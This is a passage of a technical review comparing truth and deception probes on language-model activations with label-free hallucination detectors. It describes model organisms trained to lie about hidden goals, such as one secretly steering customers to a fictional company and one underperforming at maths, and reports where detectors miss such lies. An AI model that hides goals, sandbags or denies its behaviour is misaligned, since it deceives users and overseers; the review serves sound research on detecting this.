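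Bao and colleagues also fitted probes to simple statements on all six topics and applied them to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes transferred to exam questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice benchmark), to trivia answers that the model generated, and to questions about a supplied passage. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes fitted to MMLU itself. Simple statements may make better training data than exam questions, which an 8-billion-parameter model often answers incorrectly.

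As a practical test, they sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those that the probe scored as more likely true than false. Accuracy was 55 percent over all the answers and 64 percent among the 80 percent they kept. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones. It can therefore still separate right from wrong answers somewhat after the change of format, but it misses most of the errors.

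In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and used a second model to label the answers. They then fitted one probe per dataset to activations at the end of the answer. The probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets but largely failed to transfer to or from the biology and maths datasets.

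Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The most similar pair, from two sets of general-knowledge questions, exceeded 0.7 and also transferred well. Across all pairs, probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better (r = 0.59).

A cosine below 0.5 is weak evidence that two probes detect different things. For example, the weight vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1. But if the first coordinate of the activations has a standard deviation of 1 and the other two have standard deviations of 0.01, both probes give nearly the same score to every claim, because almost all the variation in their scores comes from the first coordinate. "Orthogonal" also overstates the finding, since two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine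 of only about 0.02.

Azizian and colleagues fitted a linear probe to six datasets and tested it on a seventh, holding out each dataset in turn. Performance dropped substantially every time. Even the best weighted sum of the six other datasets' directions, with weights chosen using labelled examples from the seventh, did worse than a probe fitted directly to the seventh. The seventh dataset's direction therefore lay partly outside the space that the others spanned. A larger nonlinear detector did no better than the linear probe. But one linear probe fitted to all seven datasets came close to the seven specialised probes, so the difficulty is with tasks missing from the training data.

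Thresholds were even less reliable. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to approve at most 30 percent of the wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, it approved 34 percent on average, but the 80th percentile across runs and tasks was 69 percent. A conservative method that sets the threshold from several tasks cut the average to 9 percent, but approved only 24 percent of the correct answers.

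The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Bao and colleagues mostly tested factual knowledge, where Azizian and colleagues also found some transfer. The training labels also differed. Azizian and colleagues trained their probes on the model's own successes and failures, so the probes could pick up signs that a question was hard, and what makes a trivia question hard has little to do with what makes a maths problem hard. Matched true and false statements don't contain these signs.

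### Fabricated citations

An invented reference names something that doesn't exist, so it is false in a different way from "Paris is in Australia". In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether a truth probe can detect invented references. The probe was trained on 4,026 true and false statements built from two question sets, using activations from a compressed copy of Tülu-3-8B, an open model. At the layer that did best on held-out statements, its AUROC was 0.947.

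Naboulsi then applied the probe to 4,587 citations that the same model had written in its answers, 2,363 of them fabricated, averaging the activations over each citation's tokens. The AUROC was 0.434, slightly below chance but within the range an uninformative probe would give. Twenty probes fitted to shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on the citations, and 30 percent of them were at least as far from 0.5 as the original probe. The highest AUROC on citations at any of the 33 layers was 0.528, so using another layer would not have helped.

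A probe trained on half of the citations and tested on the other half, with no question in both, reached 0.886. The activations therefore separate real citations from fabricated ones, but along a different direction from the one that separates true statements from false ones. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached a similar 0.87 on invented entities in long answers, after training on such examples.

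The citation probe might have learned which questions were hard. To check, Naboulsi estimated how readily the untuned base model offered any citation for each question, then fitted a second probe to predict that. The second probe scored 0.522 as a detector of fabricated citations, so difficulty as measured here explains almost none of the citation probe's performance. The measure is coarse, with only five possible values. The check also doesn't cover wording, and invented references may have recognisably generic titles or author names. A classifier given only the text would show how much of the citation probe's 0.886 comes from wording.

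### Changes of wording and style

A probe can also fail when only the form of a claim changes. Haller and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (2025) by corrupting the wording of statements. Poulis and colleagues report that Haller's group also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. Haller's group attributes this to representations that rely on superficial resemblance.

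Kumar ran a similar test on the Gemma 3 deception probes that had scored at least 0.998 on familiar answers. The training examples came from system prompts that asked for either honest or false answers. Kumar then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for the 4B, 0.61 for the 12B and 0.49 for the 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the surface cues the probe had learned.

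To repair the probes, Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table shows the average AUROC on those unseen styles.

| Model | Original probe, first experiment | Original training data, second experiment | With four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Kumar concludes that the fragility is an artefact of narrow training data, but the middle column doesn't fit that explanation well. In the second experiment, the probe for the 27B model used layer 34 instead of layer 27. This change alone seems to have raised the AUROC from chance to 0.92, before Kumar added any new styles. Broader training data then raised it by about 0.06, so the choice of layer seems to have mattered more. The 4B probe also started from a higher score in the second experiment, which the layer change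 doesn't explain because it applies only to the 27B model. On the unstyled examples, the probes at layers 27 and 34 were both nearly perfect, so those scores couldn't be used to predict which probe would still work on text in a pirate accent.

### From one kind of lie to another

Kumar also compared three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, lies told during role-play, and cases from the MASK benchmark in which a model contradicts its own belief. Each probe scored at least 0.98 on its own kind, but transfer to the other kinds was erratic and varied between models. The probe for instructed false answers scored 0.75 on the MASK lies in the 12B model but 0.15 in the 27B model, where it ranked most of the pairs backwards. In the 4B model, the role-play probe transferred best, scoring 0.87 on instructed false answers and 0.85 on MASK, but in the 27B model it scored 0.22 on MASK.

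Kumar tried refitting each probe at the best layer for the target and reports that this didn't help, so the directions themselves must differ. But that analysis is hard to rely on, because it gives an average transfer AUROC of 0.60 for the 27B model before refitting, while the six transfer scores in the main results average 0.42.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies told by open models, some prompted and some trained in. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried to improve on this using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They added lies from a second dataset to the training material, read activations at one-fifth and two-thirds of the model's depth, and compared several kinds of probe on four parts of the benchmark.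 The table shows the AUROC of an ordinary logistic probe. The last column is a ceiling, from a probe fitted to half of the test set.

| Part of Liars' Bench | The lie | At 20% depth | At 66% depth | Ceiling at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Persuades the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
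| Harmful multiple choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harmful knowledge | Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Neither depth worked well on all four parts. Probing the deeper layer helped on the first two but reversed the ranking on the third. More complex probes did not solve this either. Averaged over the four parts and both depths, the logistic probe scored 0.47, and none of the five alternatives, including a quadratic probe, scored above 0.48.

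The ceilings show that a linear probe can detect most of these lies when it has labelled examples. Moustafa and colleagues measured the ceilings on activations after a follow-up question ("Was your last response deceptive?"), so part of the gap may come from the question rather than the training data. A probe fitted within one test set may also exploit incidental differences between the questions that go with each label. The ceiling could be lower on the multiple-choice part because of the suspect labels that Cooney and colleagues found there in their audit.

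The scores of 0.13 and 0.14 mean that honest replies consistently looked more deceptive than lies. In that part of the benchmark, an honest model admits to having dangerous knowledge, while a lying one denies having it. A probe that had learned to detect improper content rather than falsehood would rank the replies in this order.

### Lies that training instils

Safety researchers worry most about models that acquired a hidden aim in training and deny it when asked. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on these trained lies and on prompted ones. For prompted lies, they used the trivia test on 31 open models described earlier, with 64 system prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. For trained lies, they used their 13 model organisms, whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief.

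Cooney and colleagues fitted three detectors afresh for each model, again with thresholds that flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. The first was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe. The second, called Did-You-Lie, adds the question "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no. Its training examples were answers about which country a city is in, from models prompted to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The third doesn't use activations and classifies the model by the probabilities of its replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

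The other two detectors also did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. All three did much worse on the model organisms. The table gives median scores, and the prompted lies come from the corresponding base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
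| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe detects trained lies well above chance by AUROC (0.75), but its balanced accuracy is near chance, mostly because its threshold is strict. In the bell-curve model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 9 percent of lies at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best threshold would raise that to only about 0.68, close to the 0.65 that the Did-You-Lie probe already reaches.

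Fine-tuning models to lie was not the only cause of the drop. Cooney and colleagues also put the Gender Secret instructions in an ordinary model's system prompt, which produced the same behaviour without fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, which suggests that they don't transfer from false facts to denials of a secret. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its losses on the organisms probably come from the fine-tuning. A model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached 0.82, though the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies.

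*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on seven of these organisms and an eighth that its researchers trained, which steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The main probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, with the highest score on Bird Labs. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues.

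The two studies differ in at least four ways:

- Training data. The FIBS probes learned from about 153,000 transcripts in 28 families, while the Did-You-Lie probe learned from questions about cities. Variety by itself may not be enough, as Cooney and colleagues also tried a more varied training set for the Goldowsky-Dill probe and saw its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies slip from 0.84 to 0.81.
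- The probe. Cooney and colleagues read one layer. The main FIBS probe, called axial, is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange, so its results say little about whether a single direction would be enough.
- The score. The FIBS researchers add "Did you respond truthfully?" and insert the answer "Yes" in one run and "No" in another. They subtract one score from the other, so anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out. The Did-You-Lie probe scores only the answer that the model gives.
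- The choice of examples. The FIBS researchers kept only the lies that a monitor reading the written reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not. This leaves out the ambiguous cases.

The FIBS researchers also removed the written reasoning before scoring, so the probe couldn't detect the confession in it. In one comparison, a model organism with a certain goal and another without it gave the same denial, and the probe separated their activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

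Two further tests did not use deliberately trained model organisms. In the first, the researchers collected exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave the model a hint that led it to change its answer. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and larger models, the axial probe detected almost perfectly whether an answer differed from the model's usual one. In the second, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and all four kinds of probe in the study, including a linear one that averages over layers, scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A judge labelled those answers, and the researchers kept only the clearly truthful and clearly false ones, which makes the task easier than classifying ordinary replies.

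Where the probe failed on the organisms, it is hard to tell whether the probe or the label was wrong. The probe's AUROC on the maths organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The FIBS researchers argue, partly from tests with activation oracles, that without such an example the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal, so its denial may be sincere. Cooney and colleagues' evidence that their maths organisms hold this belief doesn't settle the question, because it covers what the organisms represent while doing maths, not while answering questions about themselves. The same issue arises with Bird Labs, where the model also denied its goal when a customer on the free tier asked about it. The probe caught only 2 percent of these denials at a false-positive rate of 2 percent. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a separate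 persona for free customers, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal.

These results don't show how much the activations contributed. As a baseline, the FIBS researchers used the same follow-up question and compared the log probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. This baseline needs no training and no access to the residual stream. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908.

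## Signals from output probabilities, repeated sampling and attention

The log-probability baseline that matched the FIBS probe is one of many signals that can be used instead of probes. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, some compare several answers to the same question, and others summarise attention weights or intermediate layers. Most need no labelled claims, so a probe has to outperform them by enough to justify collecting the labels.

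### Probabilities of the answer

Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds a piece of text. If the model gives the T tokens of an answer probabilities p₁ to p_T, each conditional on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in an answer. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a perplexity of 1.41. Detectors treat high perplexity as a sign of error. The model computes these probabilities while it writes, so scoring its own answer needs no extra computation. Scoring a supplied answer takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the model).

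Perplexity depends on an answer's wording as well as its claim. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to one wrong number in a 20-token answer and 0.99 to every other token. The answer's perplexity is 1.13. A correct answer in unusual words, with a probability of 0.8 for every token, has a perplexity of 1.25, so it looks less likely to be correct. To reduce this problem, Wang also used the lowest log probability among the tokens of the final answer.

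A more direct method is to ask the model. It receives its own question and answer in a new prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, and the detector compares the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". Let a be the total probability of the spellings of "True" as the next token, and b the total for "False". Then

P(True) = a/(a + b)

If the model gives 0.30 to "True" and 0.10 to "False", P(True) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, ignoring the 0.60 on other words. The method needs one more forward pass over the question, any source text and the answer. In OpenHalDet, their benchmark of hallucination detectors, Li and colleagues used a longer version in which the model writes a judgement, about 68 tokens on average, that ends in "Correct" or "Incorrect".

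### Disagreement between samples

A model that knows an answer should give it again when asked again. Semantic entropy, which Obeso and colleagues used as a baseline, turns this idea into a score. It takes K sampled answers, usually five or ten, and a second model groups those that imply each other in both directions. If p_c is the share of probability in group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

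Suppose four of five samples name George Eliot in different words and one names Charlotte Brontë. With equal weights, the groups have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. It would be log 5, or 1.61, if all five named different authors, and 0 if all five agreed. It would be 0 even if all five named Brontë, so the method can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

EigenScore applies the same idea to activations. The detector samples K answers, takes one activation of D numbers from each, and subtracts their average. If X is the K-by-D matrix of the results,

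EigenScore = log det((1/D) XXᵀ + αI)

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant, 0.001 in Aiersilan's version, that keeps the determinant above zero. With two samples a distance r apart, the formula becomes log α + log(α + r²/(2D)), so the score rises as the activations move apart. With more samples, it grows with the volume they span. A high score is supposed to indicate a hallucination. EigenScore reads hidden states but needs no labels, and it costs K extra answers, just as semantic entropy does.

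### Attention and intermediate layers

Each layer has several attention heads, and for each token, a head assigns weights p_j, which add up to 1, to that token and those before it. The entropy of these weights, −Σ p_j log p_j, is 0 when the head attends to a single token and highest when it spreads its attention evenly. Aiersilan averaged the entropy over the heads at the answer's last token and treated diffuse attention as a sign of hallucination.

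Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, offer a reason to expect this. The softmax function turns a head's raw scores into the weights p. Its matrix of derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose diagonal entries are p_j − p_j², so the sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is

trace = 1 − Σ p_j²

The trace is another measure of how widely attention is spread. It is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 0.99 when 100 tokens share it equally. When the trace is near 0, small changes in the raw scores hardly alter the weights, so further training would barely change the pattern. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that facts the model has learned well produce patterns with a trace near 0, and that diffuse attention suggests an answer has little support in the training data.

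A test of this hypothesis used five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B and 1,000 trivia questions. The trace fell, relative to a control group, for the 10% of questions whose correct answer gained the most probability between checkpoints. The difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²) but averaged only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the direction of the hypothesis but does not show that the effect is large enough to explain why a detector works.

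van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses log T minus the entropy, where T is the number of tokens a head can attend to. This measures how far the weights are from uniform. But van Dijk expects errors from sharp attention to a misleading token as well as from diffuse attention, so a logistic regression fitted to labelled answers decides which way each head counts. Ostmeier and colleagues fix the direction in advance, so they can average the trace over all heads without any labels.

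The logit lens takes a different approach, treating every layer as if it were the last. At the end of a transformer, a normalisation step and a matrix W_U turn the last activation into next-token probabilities. The lens applies the same step to a vector z from any layer:

lens(z) = softmax(W_U Norm(z))

The entropy of the resulting distribution measures the uncertainty in that layer's next-token prediction. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) computes this entropy at three places in every layer: the attention output, the feedforward output and the residual stream. This gives 84 numbers for a 28-layer model and 126 for a 42-layer model. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines them into one score.

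| Signal | Work beyond producing the answer | Labels needed | Takes the particular answer into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | No | Yes |
| P(True) | One pass, or a short written judgement | No | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | K more answers and a second model | No | No |
| EigenScore | K more answers | No | No |
| Attention entropy | A sum over the attention weights | Only to weight the heads | Yes |
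| Logit-lens entropy | Three uses of W_U per layer | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe | One dot product | Yes | Yes |

The compute requirements in the second column differ by a factor of about 100. Li and colleagues timed the detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on four datasets. For up to 100 examples, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, the written self-assessment 174 seconds and semantic entropy 444 seconds. Generating five more answers took nearly all of the time for semantic entropy.

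### Supplied answers: a June 2026 comparison

Aiersilan compared linear probes with EigenScore, attention entropy and two simpler measures of agreement between samples: the share of identical answers and the average similarity of their sentence embeddings. The test covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of supplied claims. The probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000. EigenScore ranged from 0.433 to 0.529, and no measure based on sampling exceeded 0.541.

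The probes did best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and at layers 19 and 20 of 28 in Qwen, except on the simple template facts, where many layers scored about equally. Small neural networks fitted to the same activations scored within 0.01 of the linear probes in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model (about 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) would lower scores by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset.

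We can learn almost nothing about sampling methods from their low scores. EigenScore and the agreement measures use only the question, and any detector that does so scores about 0.5 on a paired set, even if it measures the model's uncertainty perfectly. FEVER's claims aren't paired, but the samples there were also independent of the text being judged. Aiersilan expects sampling to score better on answers that the model generates itself.

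The comparison also omits the competing methods best suited to the task. Perplexity and P(True) both take the supplied answer into account, and SelfCheckGPT samples new responses and checks whether they support that answer, but none of the three was tested. It is fair to conclude that a probe can judge an answer someone else wrote, and that measuring how much the model's own answers vary can't.

Of the rival signals in the test, only attention entropy used the supplied answer, and its results depended on the dataset. On HaluEval-QA, which supplies a passage with each question, first-layer attention entropy scored 0.941 for Llama, 0.902 for Mistral and 0.866 for Qwen. On the other three datasets, the best of three layers scored between 0.489 and 0.774. Aiersilan attributes the higher HaluEval-QA scores to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer.

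The first layer gives the strongest signal, which suggests that attention there may simply be detecting words shared by the passage and the answer, rather than whether the passage supports the answer. No earlier layer has processed the text, so the attention weights depend mostly on which tokens are present and where they are. If the passage contains 1932 and the answer contains 1936, the token in the answer may have no match to attend to. A text-only baseline that checks whether the answer's last words occur in the passage would test this explanation.

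### Generated answers: OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on answers that the models wrote themselves, so the setup doesn't put sampling methods at a disadvantage. Their benchmark, OpenHalDet, reports results on all 17 of its datasets for four models and on seven datasets for Llama 3.3 70B. All detectors score the same answers and use the same labels, and the sampling methods all use the same five extra answers.

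The table gives the average AUROC over the 17 datasets. The linear probe is a logistic regression on two activations from the final layer. Li and colleagues call it a semantic entropy probe, after the method it is based on, but they trained it on correctness labels. The neural probe follows Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

| Model | Linear probe | Neural probe | Perplexity | P(True) | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
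|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.635 | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.778 | 0.784 | 0.732 | 0.697 | 0.603 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.622 | 0.757 | 0.648 | 0.718 | 0.588 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.692 | 0.733 | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.584 | 0.613 |

The linear probe outperforms P(True) on only one of the four models and underperforms perplexity on two, although neither P(True) nor perplexity uses labels. It does better on the seven datasets with results for Llama 3.3 70B, averaging 0.778 against 0.740 for P(True) and 0.718 for perplexity. On the four smaller models, the neural probe outperforms every label-free signal in the benchmark by 0.03 to 0.05 on average.

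Aiersilan found almost no difference between linear and neural probes, whereas here the gap is up to 0.13. One likely reason is that OpenHalDet's linear probe uses the final layer, while Aiersilan's best linear probes on ordinary text all used layers in the middle or later part of the network, before the end. The neural probe also uses the final layer by default, but its activations are prepared differently, so comparing the two rows doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Small training sets may also have hurt the linear probe, since some datasets have only about 100 training answers for thousands of coordinates.

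Li and colleagues conclude that access to more of a model's internals raises the best achievable score but does not guarantee a better one. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average score was 0.665 for detectors that use probabilities, 0.661 for those that use only text, and 0.659 for those that read internal states. Scores for detectors that read internal states ranged from 0.567, for a method that looks for a truth direction without labels, to 0.755, for a neural network trained on correctness labels.

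The family averages don't separate the effect of using internal signals from the effect of training on labels, because only some of the internal detectors use labels. EigenScore, which reads activations without labels, scored below perplexity on all four models. The successful internal detectors were mostly classifiers trained on correct and incorrect answers. But labels weren't always enough, as a classifier trained on how each layer updates the residual stream averaged only 0.59 to 0.61.

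The weakest scores in OpenHalDet are probably too high. Li and colleagues used the test set to choose the sign of each detector's score, which turns any AUROC below 0.5 into one above it, and none of their reported values is below 0.5. The bias is largest on small datasets. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, has only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. If 10 were in one class and 23 in the other, a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59 after flipping. The bias narrows the gap between good and bad detectors and may inflate the average for each detector family.

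Results also depend on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the neural probe scored 0.93 on software tool calls, compared with 0.83 for perplexity. On one-sentence news summaries, no detector exceeded 0.70 for any of the four smaller models. On a multilingual reading test with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity scored 0.79 and a measure of uncertainty over samples scored 0.80, both higher than every activation-based detector.

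Semantic entropy's poor results may partly reflect how Li and colleagues calculated it. They weighted each sample by its total likelihood, which can differ enormously between long answers. If the log likelihoods of two samples differ by 10, the likelier one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other, and the entropy is close to zero even if the answers disagree. On maths problems that need step-by-step solutions, semantic entropy scored 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the samples' average negative log likelihood scored 0.76. Semantic entropy might score higher with a different weighting.

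Checking the samples against the answer also worked better than measuring how much the samples varied. A version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a text-similarity model had average scores of 0.59 to 0.72 on the four models and beat semantic entropy on each. In Obeso and colleagues' study of invented entities, semantic entropy scored 0.16 lower than the linear probe on long factual answers, where one sample can contain dozens of claims.

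### Confident errors about company finances

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error when the model repeats the same wrong answer, and Wang studied this case. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered numerical questions about company filings from the FinQA and TAT-QA benchmarks. The questions require the model to find figures in a table or text and use them in a calculation, such as a percentage change. A program graded the answers with a tolerance of 2 percent.

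Wang called an answer confident if all eight resampled answers agreed with it. On FinQA, 15 to 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Semantic entropy and similar measures can't separate these wrong answers from the correct ones, because the samples are unanimous in both cases.

Over all answers, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for P(True) and 0.59 to 0.71 for the best log-probability measure. Wang also trained a classifier on the same labels as the probe to combine P(True) with three log-probability measures, and it reached 0.70 to 0.76. On FinQA, the probe beat this classifier by 0.08 for Qwen, 0.05 for Gemma and 0.02 for Llama, but on TAT-QA there was no clear difference for any model.

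The probe's lead over the output signals was wider among confident answers. The probe scored 0.68 to 0.77, and the best single output signal scored 0.55 to 0.63. On FinQA, the lead was 0.15 for Qwen and Llama and 0.13 for Gemma. The selection explains some of the drop in the output signals' scores, because a group chosen for its consistency contains few answers that the model gave low probability. The comparison is still relevant because a user who already discounts hesitant answers needs help with this group.

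It is less clear what the probe detects. Wang fitted the same kind of probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it recovered most of the advantage. Access to the answer added at most 0.04. The probe may therefore be recognising the types of question that the model gets wrong rather than false answers. In a second control, a probe fitted to activations from a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions. Wang attributes this to surface features of the text and treats about 0.63 as the baseline instead of 0.5.

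Recognising hard questions can still be useful. If reviewers could check only 20 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers on FinQA, choosing them by the probe's score would catch 45 percent of the errors, compared with 38 percent for the combined output signals, 37 percent for P(True) and 20 percent for a random choice. But the probe's performance fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse. That drop is about as large as its lead among confident answers. Wang concludes that the probe works only for the task it was trained on.

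### Why only paired comparisons count

Each row of the next table compares a probe with a competing method from the same study, tested on the same answers or the same set of datasets. Results in different rows aren't comparable. All the probes are linear except Yang and colleagues', which is a neural network.

| Study | Claims | Probe on activations | Rival signal | Rival's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
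| Aiersilan | Supplied, HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | First-layer attention entropy | 0.866–0.941 |
| Aiersilan | Supplied, TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | EigenScore and agreement | 0.433–0.541 |
| Li and colleagues | Generated, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.778 | Perplexity | 0.732 |
| Li and colleagues | Generated, Qwen3-8B | 0.622 | P(True) | 0.718 |
| Wang | Generated, all answers | 0.73–0.79 | P(True) | 0.66–0.73 |
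| Wang | Generated, confident answers | 0.68–0.77 | Best output signal | 0.55–0.63 |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Generated, same dataset as training | 0.868 | Attention trace, with labels | 0.867 |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Generated, different dataset | 0.739 | Attention trace, no labels | 0.736 |
| Yang and colleagues | Four question-answering sets | 0.767 | Perplexity | 0.630 |
| Yang and colleagues | Same | 0.767 | Logit-lens entropy, with labels | 0.878 |

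Comparing rows from different studies can be misleading. Yang and colleagues and Aiersilan both tested a neural probe modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, using Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval-QA. Yang and colleagues report a score of 0.773 and Aiersilan reports 0.998. That difference of 0.225 is larger than most gaps between methods within a single study. The studies differ in the number of examples (10,000 and 400), how they chose the layer and how they prepared the text, and any of these could contribute. In Yang and colleagues' study, the only one that tested both methods, the logit lens scored 0.905, well above the probe's 0.773. Comparing that 0.905 with Aiersilan's 0.998 would suggest the opposite ranking.

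Van Dijk's comparison has the same weakness. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on several documents, a classifier trained on attention divergence scored 0.78 with Mistral-7B. Van Dijk compared this with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for perplexity, but took those two figures from another group's paper. Both papers used the same model and dataset, but they may have differed in the questions sampled, the answers and the rules for labelling them. The classifier was also trained on labelled data, which semantic entropy and perplexity don't use.

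In Van Dijk's check on TriviaQA, prompt length, answer length and the number of digits scored near chance or weakly in the wrong direction, so the attention signal doesn't just measure length. Van Dijk also found that removing the 50 heads with the largest weights didn't lower the AUROC, which suggests that many heads carry overlapping information.

### What the labels add

Ostmeier and colleagues' study is the clearest test of what labels contribute, because it varies how closely the training data match the test data. They used five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and questions on trivia, medicine, maths and fact-checking. When training and test answers came from the same dataset, a logistic regression on the attention traces of all heads did about as well as one on final-layer hidden states, scoring 0.867 compared with 0.868.

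The plain average of the attention traces over all heads, which uses no labels, scored 0.736. The hidden-state probe scored 0.739 when trained on a different dataset, so its labels gave it almost no advantage. Ostmeier and colleagues also report that the probe lost 0.299 when moved to a new dataset, which would leave it at about 0.57. That conflicts with the 0.739 and would put the probe well behind the average of the attention traces.

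The label-free average scored 0.88 on maths and 0.81 on medical questions, but only 0.69 on trivia and 0.63 on fact-checking. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the output probabilities was a better signal. A user without labels for a task can't check which signal suits it, though the average has the advantage that its direction is fixed before anyone sees the data.

Classifiers may transfer better between tasks when they have fewer inputs. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four question-answering benchmarks and tested them on another. Over the twelve pairs, the average AUROC was 0.848 for the classifier that used logit-lens entropies and 0.678 for the neural probe on activations. The first has about 100 inputs, each with a similar meaning across tasks, while the second has thousands and can fit patterns that separate the classes in only one benchmark. But three of the four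 benchmarks supply a text to answer from, so these transfers are easier than one from trivia to arithmetic.

Labels help most when they come from the task the probe will run on and the model's errors are consistent, as with confident mistakes about company finances. A probe is also a good choice for checking supplied answers, since sampling the model reveals little about text it didn't write, though perplexity and P(True) are worth testing alongside it. On a new task, or with few labelled answers, label-free signals are often as good as a probe, and perplexity takes no extra work to record. Label-free signals can do better even on short factual answers, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B in Obeso and colleagues' trivia test.

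## Other ways of reading the same activations

A linear probe needs labelled claims and can only take a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Other methods use the same activations without one or both of these limits. Some look for a direction without labels, some use a more flexible classifier, and the most elaborate train a second language model to describe the activation in words.

### Directions found without labels

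Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true. It turns each claim into two texts, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No.", and takes an activation from each. A linear probe followed by the logistic function gives these two activations the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, write the loss for one claim as

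(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

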